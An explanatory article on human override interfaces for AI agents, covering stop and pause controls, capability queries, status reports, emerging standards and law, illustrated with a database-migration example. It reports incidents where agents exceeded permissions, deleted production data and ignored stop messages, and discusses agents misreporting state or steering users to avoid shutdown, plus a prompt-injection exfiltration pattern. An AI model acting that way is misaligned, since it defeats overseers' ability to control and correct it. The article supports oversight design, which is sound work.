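# Capability queries and status reports in human override interfaces for AI agents

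## What a human override interface is and what information it carries

A human override interface is the set of controls through which a person can pause, stop, redirect or take over from an AI agent, or undo what it has done. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for instance by editing files, querying databases or sending messages, over many steps with little human input between them. The person or team with authority to intervene is the overseer. The interface also has to carry information, because an overseer who stops an agent without knowing what it is doing may cause more damage than the agent would have. The overseer gets this information through capability queries, which are requests for what the agent can currently do, and status reports, which describe the agent's current state, its finished and pending actions, and their effects.

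### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action, which runs the model's tool calls, holds its permissions and keeps its logs.

The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a history of the run so far. The model outputs text, which may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command or query a database. The harness checks that its permissions cover the call, executes it, adds the result to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. The loop ends when the model outputs a message without a tool call, usually a summary of the work, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

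The model therefore never accesses the database directly. It receives only the text of the results, so if the harness shortens or loses a result, anything the model later writes about its work will have the same gap. The model also cannot answer a question until its turn. It may produce no output for several minutes while a long tool call runs, and an overseer who wants to know what is happening has to ask the harness or wait.

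Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent has one credential, which lets it write to the new database. It shares the work with two subagents, which are agents that it starts and instructs. An engineer at the company is the overseer. For most of the job, only some of the records will be in the new database, so the effect of any intervention depends on when it happens.

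### The commands, and the information beside them

| Function | What it does | In the record migration |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent and keeps its state, so that it can resume | Copying halts while the engineer looks into an odd error |
| Stop | Ends the run | No more records move, and those already copied stay where they are |
| Redirect | Changes the goal, the limits or the next steps during the run | The engineer tells the agent to leave closed accounts behind |
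| Take over | Puts the overseer in direct control | The engineer copies the remaining records by hand |
| Undo | Reverses actions already taken | The copied records come out of the new database |
| Capability query | Asks what the agent can do now | Can it still write to the new database? Can it delete from it? |
| Status report | Describes present state, finished and pending actions, and effects | How many records have arrived, and what are the subagents doing? |

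Most of these commands come in several versions. *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a draft list of requirements for agents that run communications networks, lists a hard stop both with and without an immediate reversal of the agent's changes. An overseer might also undo only one failed step, a whole task, or several related tasks from the same conversation. Redirection, which the draft calls correction, can mean restating the goal, adding a constraint, supplying facts the agent lacked, or editing its pending actions before they take effect.

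The word "can" in a capability query may refer to what the agent is allowed to do, what its tools and credentials let it do, or what it is likely to succeed at.

### Self-reports and independent records

The engineer can learn about the migration's progress from the agent or from another source. A self-report is a capability answer or status report that the model itself writes. An independent record is evidence about the agent's actions, or their effects, that the model did not write and cannot alter. For example, the agent's final message "all 10,000 records moved" is a self-report, while a count of rows that the engineer runs against the new database is an independent record. The difference matters because agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong.

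Items are easy to misclassify because where text is stored reveals little about who wrote it. Ma and colleagues require unalterable audit logs and also want overseers to see the agent's reasoning, its confidence scores and the evidence behind its decisions. Both requirements seem sensible, but an unalterable log guarantees only that the text hasn't changed since it was logged. If the model gave its plan a confidence of 0.95, that number is still a self-report, however securely the harness stores it.

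Tool results can mislead in the same way. If the agent wrote the migration script, and the script's last line prints "migration complete", the harness will log a sentence that the model composed. That log entry is good evidence that the script ran to its last line, but it does little to show that the records arrived.

Independent records, such as logs of past calls, cover only what has already happened, and they may run to thousands of lines when the overseer has a minute to decide. To learn the agent's next step and its estimate of whether that step will work, the overseer depends at least in part on what the model writes.

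### A design from robotics

One fairly complete design comes from work on embodied agents, which are agents that control robots. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, take the authority to execute away from the agent altogether. The agent may only propose an action. A separate governance layer decides whether the action may go ahead, watches it while it runs, and handles recovery if it fails. This layer is the only route from the agent to the robot. One of its components is a Human Override Interface, which a deploying organisation can set to five authority modes:

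- approval-required, in which a human confirms an action before it starts;
- approval-on-escalation, in which a human confirms only high-risk actions;
- interrupt-enabled, in which a human may pause or stop the agent at any time;
- takeover-enabled, in which a human may assume direct control;
- review-only, in which a human inspects the work afterwards.

The interface shows the human the current action and its context, why the system escalated, and information about the risk. It records the human's decision and logs every intervention for later audit. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a mobile robot has to fetch an object from a space it shares with people. The governance layer permits the grasp but lowers its force and speed. When a person then walks into the robot's zone, the layer pauses the robot and escalates to a human supervisor. The robot resumes once the space is clear.

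The information the overseer needs depends on the mode. In approval-required mode, the overseer needs a good account of an action that has not happened yet, so the agent's proposal is important. In review-only mode, the action has already happened, and the overseer relies almost entirely on the audit log. The log in this design holds the agent's proposals, the governance layer's decisions, readings from the robot, alerts, interventions and outcomes. By the test above, the proposals are self-reports and most of the rest is independent.

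The design has no feature called a capability query, but it contains much of the information needed to answer one. Each of the robot's skills has a manifest, a structured file that lists the skill's inputs, the conditions under which it is valid, the permissions it requires, its risk level, and how to reverse it. The governance layer reads these files instead of relying only on the agent's free-form description. An overseer could therefore find out the robot's skills and the permissions they need without asking the model. The manifest does not include the chance that a skill will succeed on a particular occasion. The agent can attach a confidence value to its proposal, but that value is a self-report.

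There is little evidence that all this works. Qin and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. The system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval when the override interface was in place, and let all such requests through when it was not. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the gate is a rule that refuses unapproved requests. The approvals were drawn at random rather than given by people. Qin and colleagues say they tested the gate, not human judgement, and leave a user study to later work.

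Their monitoring figures also need care. The execution monitor caught 61.3% of the violations that arose while an action was running, and 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close. But the monitor is simulated, and the researchers set its probability of catching a violation in each environment, at an average of 0.60. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects that assumption and is little evidence of what a real monitor would catch. It still illustrates that, in any such interface, an overseer who learns of trouble only through a monitor's alerts will not learn of trouble the monitor misses.

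### Keeping the controls outside the model

An agent is interruptible if its operators can safely pause it, redirect it, stop it or reverse its actions at any moment, and if it cannot interfere with the controls they use. The main design advice is therefore to build the override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system.

An operator can instead send the model a message asking it to stop. This can work, and it may be the natural way to redirect the model. But the message has no effect until the model's next turn, and then only if the model acts on it. In a stop outside the loop, the harness refuses all further tool calls, or an administrator revokes the credential. Ma and colleagues explicitly require emergency commands to take effect whatever the state of the model's reasoning, even if the agent has fallen into an endless loop or has stopped responding.

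In the record migration, the engineer could revoke the one write credential. If all three agents use it, any new writes they attempt would then fail. Killing the lead agent's process would be a less reliable way to stop the writes, because the subagents might continue without it. Neither action would remove the records already copied. Reversing an agent's effects is a separate job from halting it, and it falls to whoever controls the environment where the agent acted, which may be the company, its cloud provider or both.

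A good interface also offers options between letting the agent run and terminating it. It might slow the agent's tool calls, pause the agent, cut it off from sensitive systems, and terminate it only if these measures fail. The organisation that deploys the agent has to decide how serious a problem must be to justify each step.

Capability queries and status reports cannot be moved outside the model as completely as the stop button can. The harness can report which permissions are in force, which calls have run and what they returned, even if the model is stuck. But it has access to the agent's intentions only through the model's output. A designer can therefore make the stop button work without the model's cooperation, but the overseer will still depend on the model for some of the information needed to decide when to press it.

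### How far standardisation has come

Override interfaces have no common standard yet. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft from July 2026, is the most direct survey of this gap. Internet drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This one is an individual submission by engineers from Huawei, Cisco, Telefonica and the Chinese operator CMCC. It has no official standing and lapses in January 2027 unless its writers renew it. On 25 August 2026, the IETF still listed only the original version, 00.

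Wu and colleagues find no standard interface that lets an authorised party outside the agent's own software signal an intervention and get a guaranteed response. Operators have other controls, some of which come from general computing infrastructure, such as killing a process, revoking a key, suspending an account or blocking network traffic. Wu and colleagues call these largely binary, since the agent either runs or does not. Killing a process also discards the agent's state, leaves no trace for later diagnosis, and cannot single out one type of action.

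Other controls are specific to particular agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. LangGraph, for example, lets a developer pause a run and resume it after a human replies, but the developer has to write the pause into the agent's code, and nobody can use it from outside the framework. If the company in the migration case had built its agent in LangGraph and later moved to another framework, it would probably have to rebuild its override controls.

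OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for collecting logs and traces from running software. According to Wu and colleagues, it has no way to mark a step in a trace as high-risk, suspended and waiting for human approval, and no native support for recording an agent's reasoning or confidence. An overseer relying on such a trace might not be able to tell whether an agent is waiting for permission or just slow.

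Wu and colleagues write about communications networks, and they have some reason to stress what is missing because they are arguing for a new protocol. Still, they complain mainly that each framework has its own controls and none of them connect, and this seems likely to be true beyond such networks.

Other proposals address parts of the same problem. Ma and colleagues set out requirements in a companion draft, now in its second version, and deliberately leave the choice of protocol open. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a procedure for an agent that reaches the limit of its authorisation or competence and needs a human decision. It reached version 07 in September 2026 and is also an individual submission. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), an earlier proposal for human confirmation of agents' decisions, has expired.

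*Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a change to the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol that connects agents to tools. The protocol's 28 July 2026 version lets an agent pause for human approval without holding a connection open while it waits. This version came out after Wu and colleagues had posted their draft, and it narrows the gap somewhat. However, the pause begins when the agent reaches an action that needs approval, so it doesn't let an overseer interrupt the agent at a time of their choosing.

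The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme on agent standards in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three strands as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, none of which is specifically about human intervention.

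## Why an overseer needs to know an agent's capabilities and status

An overseer decides whether to delegate a task to an agent and then, while it runs, whether to let it continue. If something looks wrong, the overseer can pause the agent, stop it, redirect it or undo its work. Each decision depends on a different fact, and an overseer who lacks that fact can choose badly even when all the controls work.

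### The fact behind each decision

Before delegating a task, an overseer needs to know what the agent could do with the access it receives, as well as whether it is likely to succeed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported failures involving AI agents and the people who used or encountered them. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated permissions. It bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need, deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. In the record migration, the engineer should find out before the run whether the agent's write credential also permits deletion.

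An overseer deciding whether to let an agent continue needs to know whether its actions still match the task. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and had no reason to intervene until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

A pause is the right choice only if the work can wait. If the migration agent pauses halfway through a batch, it may leave part of the database locked for everyone else, or its login may expire before it resumes. The engineer also has to know whether the two subagents have paused.

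Before stopping the agent, the overseer needs to know whether it has reached a safe stopping point, where halting leaves no change half-finished. The overseer also needs to know what will keep running afterward. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt running systems, Perez (2026) points out that other software may still carry out instructions that a model issued before it stopped.

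An overseer has to know an agent's current plan and pending actions to redirect it. In another incident from Wang and colleagues, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and prompted it to move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 had left the wallet. If the engineer tells the migration agent not to migrate closed accounts, the instruction may come too late for the batch the agent is about to send.

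Whether an overseer can undo an agent's work depends on what the agent changed and whether the means of reversing it still exist. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a booking system and could not restore the person's place. The migration is easier to reverse than either of these, as long as someone has a list of the rows the agent wrote and nobody has edited them since.

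### What a status report is worth

Suppose the engineer notices an odd error during the migration and estimates a 0.2 probability that the run is faulty. A faulty run will cost the company 200 if it continues. Stopping prevents that loss but costs 50 if the agent is in mid-transaction, partway through a set of changes that belong together, and 5 if it is at a safe stopping point. The two states are equally likely, whether or not the run is faulty. For simplicity, the engineer must either stop the agent now or let it finish.

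Continuing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 200 = 40, whether the agent is at a safe stopping point or in the middle of a transaction. Stopping causes a smaller loss than that at a safe stopping point but a larger one mid-transaction, so a report of the agent's state can change the overseer's decision.

| What the engineer receives | Best choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Stop | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.5 |
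| An accurate report | Stop if safe, continue if in mid-transaction | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5 |
| A report that calls 30% of mid-transaction states safe | Stop if reported safe, otherwise continue | 0.5 × 5 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.35 × 40 = 24 |
| A report that calls every state safe | Stop | 27.5 |

The accurate report saves 5, so the engineer should give up at most 5 to get it, including any damage the agent does while the engineer waits for the answer. The report with 30% errors still saves 3.5. A report that lists every state as safe saves nothing, because the engineer stops the agent every time, as they would without it.

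Errors in the other direction raise the expected cost more. Suppose the agent is always right about mid-transaction states but reports 30% of safe ones as mid-transaction. An engineer who believes it will sometimes let the run continue, at an expected cost of 40, when stopping would have cost 5. The overall expected cost becomes 0.35 × 5 + 0.65 × 40 = 27.75, slightly worse than with no report at all. Both faulty reports are right 85% of the time, so a designer cannot judge from accuracy alone whether a status report is useful. An agent with some reason to avoid being stopped would also tend to err in this direction, reporting safe states as mid-transaction.

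Knowing for certain whether the run was faulty would be more valuable here than knowing the state of the transaction. The engineer would then stop only the faulty runs, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 27.5 = 5.5. This would save 22, more than four times as much as an accurate report of the agent's state would. The figures are invented, and different ones would change the ratio, but a designer can do the same calculation for a real system before deciding which facts the interface should show.

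### Why obeying a stop command is not enough

An agent that misreports its state is not under control, even if it stops as soon as someone tells it to. Research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from humans without undermining it, explains why, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a formal account.

In this model, the agent acts first. A human with some information about the situation then decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent decides how to respond. The running example is a future chatbot that its developers have trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could escape shutdown by ignoring the request and opening a new chat window. It could also escape without disobeying anyone, by steering the conversation so that the user never makes the request.

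Carey and Everitt therefore set three conditions for what they call shutdown instructability:

- obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty, along with any subagents;
- vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, continuing has a worse expected outcome than stopping;
- caution: shutting the agent down does not leave the human worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline.

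They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected outcome at least as good as that baseline. Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself too costly to stop. The migration agent fails this condition if we count only the costs in the example above, because stopping it costs 27.5 on average. Smaller batches might reduce that cost.

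The vigilance condition requires the human to request shutdown whenever E[U | I] < E[U′ | I], where I is the human's information, U is the value of the outcome, and U′ is its value if the agent shuts down. The agent must behave in a way that ensures the human meets this condition.

A human can be vigilant while knowing very little, for example by always requesting shutdown. The engineer who has no status report and stops the run, at an expected cost of 27.5, is also vigilant. More information lets a vigilant human stop the agent less often, which accounts for the saving of 5 from an accurate report.

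Suppose instead that the agent always claims to be in mid-transaction, and the engineer believes it and lets it run. The definition bases expected outcomes on the agent's actual behaviour. Since this agent gives the same report whether or not it is in mid-transaction, the report carries no information. The expected loss is still 27.5 from stopping and 40 from continuing. The engineer should have stopped the agent but did not, so the vigilance condition fails, even though the agent would have obeyed any command.

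The conditions concern the agent's behaviour, not its intentions, so an honest mistake in a report can break the vigilance condition just as a lie can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which an agent may improperly influence the shutdown decision for a while, provided that it shuts down later. The agent that always claimed to be in mid-transaction could meet that definition.

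Carey and Everitt examine causal indifference, a method for building an agent that prepares for a shutdown request but has no incentive to influence whether it comes. The method removes a motive to mislead the human, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to inform them. An indifferent agent could still leave the engineer to guess about the state of the transaction, so a designer who wants useful reports must ask for them separately.

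Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building the reporting into the agent's goal. Their agent's one overriding objective would be to keep a designated human able to understand, guide, correct and control it. It would accept shutdown, volunteer its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws, and ask for advice before irreversible or ambiguous steps. In one of the stories they wrote to teach a model the idea, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door because spoiled food would be an irreversible loss, then tells the human in case the door was open for a reason. A migration agent of this sort would ask before deleting the old copies of the records.

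The proposal is a research agenda with no experiments, so it provides no evidence that anyone can train such an agent. Even a perfectly willing agent would have only the information that the harness passed to it. The theory does establish that control requires more than a guaranteed response to the stop button.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closer than most laws to treating information as part of human control. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, which include certain regulated products, their safety components, and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

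Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. These overseers must also be able to interrupt the system, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the system's performance and its human oversight measures.

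Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement came in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026. The paper also points out that an agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent. A tool that moves customer records between a company's databases would probably fall outside both groups, so its provider would have no duty under Article 14 to fit a stop button.

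The Act also contains little about live information. The provider writes the Article 13 instructions before deployment, so they can describe what the system does in general but not what it is doing at a given moment. The deployer's monitoring duty depends on those instructions. Perez adds that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one. For an agent, both depend on which part someone halts (the model, its access to tools, or the server it runs on) and on what they preserve at each step.

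Other instruments offer less. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company frameworks, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Only three provide a way to stop a system in operation: the AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The Korean law lets the heads of central government agencies demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The Vietnamese law requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and to notify the authorities.

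None of the forty specifies the order in which to halt the parts of a system, and only one, a 2026 Chinese regulation on human-like AI services, addresses what to preserve. It requires a provider that restricts or stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. An overseer needs such records to undo an agent's work. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require companies to preserve a model's weights and telemetry when an authority orders a stop.

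Among the company documents, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closest to a duty to inform. It requires that the people responsible for oversight can understand when and how to override or interrupt a system, but this requirement is only Microsoft's own policy. Perez does not claim that the survey is exhaustive. Still, a designer is unlikely to find a specification in current law of what an agent must report while it runs.

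### Little control between delegation and shutdown

Recorded incidents suggest that products have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident could fall under several. They also coded each incident by autonomy. In 453, a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and in the other 242, the agent took the lead. All 12 modes occurred in both groups.

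Three of the modes concern control. In 81 incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed. In 42, the people affected had no effective way to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues conclude that these interfaces let users hand over authority but gave them almost no means of limiting it.

The limits that did exist often turned off a whole capability. Figma, a design software company, disabled a feature that kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, because it had no narrower constraint to apply. Limits that users typed as instructions were unreliable. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes.

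Stop commands sent as messages, which depend on the model to act on them, could fail too. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw start bulk-deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She sent it repeated messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and killed the process.

Controls between these extremes, such as narrower permissions or a hold on one type of action, are useful only if the overseer knows which part of the work to restrict. Without that knowledge, the engineer in the migration can only let everything run or halt everything.

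The counts do not measure how often each failure happens in practice. Public repositories probably over-represent severe cases, consumer products and stories in English-language media, and they miss problems that companies caught internally. Wang and colleagues assigned only 38 incidents to limited visibility, the smallest of the 12 groups, in which users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or planned to do. That figure may understate the importance of status information, because incident reports describe the harm more fully than the interaction that led to it. In 152 incidents, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people, and better status reports might have exposed some of those errors sooner.

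### When to stop first and ask later

An experienced operator might object that in an emergency, the overseer should stop the agent at once and investigate afterwards rather than read status reports first.

The migration example shows when it is right to stop without asking. Stopping costs 50 at worst, and continuing has an expected cost of 200 times the probability of a fault. If that probability is above 0.25, stopping is better whatever the transaction's state, so a report about the transaction couldn't change the decision. Below 0.025, continuing is better in either state. A report can change the decision only between those two values, and the engineer's estimate of 0.2 is in that range. The general rule is to stop without asking if the expected loss from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping at the worst moment. It also makes sense to stop at once if waiting for an answer would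 cost more than the answer is worth, which is 5 in the example.

The rule assumes that the overseer knows how much harm a stop could do at the worst moment. Perez contrasts an escalator with a process plant. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. At a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release of material that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained people have to shut it down in a set order. Carey and Everitt similarly note that simply switching off an AI system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. The designers of such a system must work out how to halt it safely before anyone relies on stopping first.

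Some failures happen too fast for an overseer to read a status report and react, or even to reach a stop button. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. It used an access token that the company's hosting service had issued for managing web domains, but that also allowed it to delete production data. A capability query before the run might have helped if it had revealed what the token allowed.

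Stopping first also leaves most of the questions to be answered later. After an emergency stop in the migration, the engineer still has to find out how many records arrived, whether the subagents have halted, and whether a half-written batch needs repair. The agent may no longer be running to answer, so the harness and the databases must hold enough information for the engineer to reconstruct what it did.

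## How to ask what an agent can do now

Suppose the engineer in the record migration asks the agent, "Can you delete customer records?", and it answers no. The agent might truthfully mean that the company has forbidden deletions, even though the agent's credential would still let it delete every row in the new database. The engineer could then wrongly conclude that no deletion can happen.

A capability query should specify whether "can" refers to the agent's authority, reach, or competence. Authority is what the agent has permission to do. Reach is what its tools and credentials make possible, with or without permission. Competence is what it is likely to succeed at.

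### Where authority, reach and competence differ

The migration agent's instructions forbid it to delete records. Its credential still allows deletion, because the administrator who created the credential chose a standard role that covers inserting, changing and deleting rows. In trials on a copy of the database, the agent restored deleted records correctly only about half the time. If it deleted records by mistake, the engineer would be unwise to let it restore them.

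An agent that has permission to act but lacks access, for example because its credential has expired, stalls, and the engineer can renew the credential. When an agent has access to do something it isn't permitted to do, only the model's compliance prevents the forbidden action. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database was in this position. In the migration, the engineer could close the gap with a credential that only inserts rows, but the agent could then no longer remove a faulty batch it had just written. If the agent has permission and access but little skill, no permission check will catch the problem, and the engineer has to test the agent first or give the work to someone else.

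### Indirect reach

An agent can often use one tool to get another, so a list of its tools may understate what it can do. One way to find everything it can do is to work in rounds. R₀ is the set of actions the agent can take with its current tools and credentials. R₁ is R₀ plus the actions it could take with anything it can obtain through R₀. R₂ extends R₁ in the same way, and the process ends when a round adds nothing new.

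For the migration agent, R₀ includes running scripts, writing to the new database and starting subagents. A script can install software packages, so R₁ includes whatever those packages do. A script can also read files in the agent's workspace. If one of those files holds a password for the company's backup service, R₁ also includes deleting the backups. If the backups contain more passwords, R₂ is larger still.

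A lead agent can do more through subagents if the harness gives them default tools that the lead agent lacks. An agent may also pass work to agents that another organisation runs. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), an internet draft that has since expired, describes several ways of doing this. In a "sidebar", the first agent consults a second one out of the user's sight. In a "blind transfer", it hands the user over to the second agent and cannot access the conversation that follows. In either case, an overseer who asked only the first agent about its capabilities would learn little about the second agent's.

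Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post discusses agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to send out the private data. Users routinely combine tools from several suppliers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and can't be judged from the description of any single tool.

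If an agent has a command line and open internet access, nobody can realistically list everything it can do. It is more practical to shorten the list by blocking package installation, limiting the network addresses the agent can contact, and keeping other credentials out of its workspace.

### Who can answer

The permission system is the best source on what an agent is allowed to do, because it can report the rules it uses to approve or refuse tool calls. Instructions in the prompt also set limits, but the harness may not enforce them, as in the Replit incident. The answer to a capability query should therefore list these instructions separately.

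Authority also depends on where the agent is working and for whom. In the robotics design described earlier, Qin and colleagues give each environment its own profile of rules, since an action that is acceptable in simulation may need human approval when people are nearby. Rosenberg and Jennings distinguish an agent that works through an organisation's service account from one that uses a token granted by an individual user. The two agents might make the same request with different permissions.

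To find out what an agent can do, someone has to inspect the systems it can access. Most databases can list the rights attached to a credential. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a command that checks whether an account may perform a given action.

The engineer can also use a harmless probe, such as a delete command whose condition matches no row. If the database refuses the command, the credential probably lacks the right to delete. If it reports that it deleted zero rows, the credential has that right. Some databases run other code whenever they receive a delete command, so it is safer to try the probe on a copy first. The probe has to use the agent's credential and run from the agent's machine, because a probe from the engineer's laptop would test the engineer's access instead. A successful probe proves that a route exists, but a failed one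 doesn't rule out other routes or a later success.

An overseer can judge an agent's competence from test results and past outcomes. Suppose the agent copied 198 of 200 test batches correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is then about 96.4% to 99.7%. If the migration consists of 100 batches of 100 records, and failures are independent, the chance that every batch succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Using the ends of the interval instead of 0.99 gives a range of 0.03 to 0.76. An agent can thus be very good at copying a single batch and still more likely than not to fail somewhere in the job, so the overseer should ask how likely it is to succeed at each batch and at the whole job.

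The overseer can also ask the model, as a supplement to these sources. The model may be the only source on an untested task, or the quickest way to learn that a tool has failed twice in the last minute. But the harness may never have given the model a list of its credential's permissions, and models often predict their own success badly. If the model's answer conflicts with a permission record or a probe, the overseer should go by the record or probe.

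### Agent Cards

Developers have already standardised some ways for software to declare its capabilities, mainly so that other software can find and use it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google contributed to the Linux Foundation, is an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. It had reached version 1.0.0 by July 2026. An agent that follows A2A declares its capabilities in an Agent Card, a structured file at a fixed location on its website.

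An A2A agent card must give the agent's name, description and version, the addresses and formats for communicating with it, its capabilities, and its skills, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Each skill has a name, a description and tags. The "capabilities" field is narrower than its name suggests. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, its entries include whether the agent can push updates about a task to the caller and whether it offers a fuller card to callers who log in. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists one skill, "Say hi", and its capabilities field shows that the agent can stream its output but cannot push notifications.

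The card gives little detail because A2A is a standard for agents that cooperate without access to one another's internals. A caller only needs to know what service an agent offers and how to request it. The migration agent's card might list a skill called "migrate records", but it would have no standard field for details an overseer needs, such as the agent's database credential, prohibitions or success rate. The card can include security requirements, but these describe how callers prove their identity to the agent. A reader could easily mistake them for a list of what the agent itself can access.

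A publisher can sign its card, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes how software fetches the publisher's key and checks the signature against the card's contents. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the listed skills work. Many cards may not follow the standard. Lane (2026) wrote *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* after building a directory of cards for the website APIs.io.

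### Tool lists in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is more useful to an overseer because it describes individual tools. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the harness that connects to it. The two used to negotiate capabilities in a handshake at the start of each connection. The version of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), and the client now declares its capabilities with every request.

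A client can ask for a server's capabilities by sending a query called server/discover. Every server must support this query, but clients don't have to send it. The answer is broad. In the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the server reports that it supports "tools" and "resources" but doesn't list any. It also supplies its own name and version. The protocol does not verify these, and clients should not rely on them for security decisions.

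The details are in a separate tool list. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to return the tools currently available to the client that requests them. Each entry gives the tool's name and input format, and usually a description. The server may tailor the list to the credential sent with the request, for example by leaving out tools that credential doesn't permit. The engineer should therefore request the list with the agent's credential, since an administrator's login might return a longer one. Servers don't have to tailor the list, so it may still include tools the agent isn't permitted to use.

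Entries may also carry four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a server gives no hints, the client should assume the worst case for each. An overseer could use these hints, but they may be wrong, since a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the design discussion how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. According to the Model Context Protocol post, a company can use hints from its own servers to decide which calls need confirmation, but it should treat hints from unknown servers as informational at best. When the post came out in March 2026, no client displayed the hints in its approval prompts.

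Each list covers one server. If the migration agent uses the new database through such a server, the list may include a tool for deleting records. It won't include what the agent could do by running a script or using its other servers. It also has no field for the company's prohibitions or the tool's success rate. The Model Context Protocol's contributors are discussing a draft proposal that would add preflight checks on tools. They have also left open whether hints should be able to change between calls, which might let a server describe the risk of a particular deletion.

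### How a drone declares its capabilities

MAVLink, a messaging protocol for drones that is much older than either of these, lets a ground station ask a drone's autopilot for its capabilities. The autopilot replies with its software versions and a 64-bit number in which each assigned bit stands for one supported feature. One bit indicates whether the autopilot accepts a command to terminate the flight in an emergency, so an operator can check for this override before take-off. Agent Cards and tool lists have no equivalent standard field.

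These bits show what the software supports, which usually changes only when someone updates the software. The drone also repeatedly sends a separate status message about its current condition. This message has separate lists of the sensors and other subsystems that are present, enabled and healthy. A satellite receiver, for example, might be present and enabled but unhealthy. If the drone can't carry out a command, its reply shows whether it doesn't support the command or just can't carry it out yet.

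A bit works only when both sides have agreed in advance on exactly what it means, and "can migrate customer records" is too vague for that. But the division into present, enabled and healthy would suit an agent's tools well. The harness could report that the database tool is installed, that the harness's rules permit the tool, and that the last call to it succeeded, without querying the model.

| | Authority | Reach | Competence | Freshness |
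|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Not covered | Skills, as the publisher describes them | Not covered | Web caching rules, if the publisher sets them |
| Tool list | Partly, if the server tailors the list to the credential | Tools on one server | Not covered | A lifetime on each list, and optional change notices |
| MAVLink | Not covered | Supported features, one bit each | Health of subsystems, but no success rates | No expiry on capabilities, repeated status messages |

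### A full answer for the record migration

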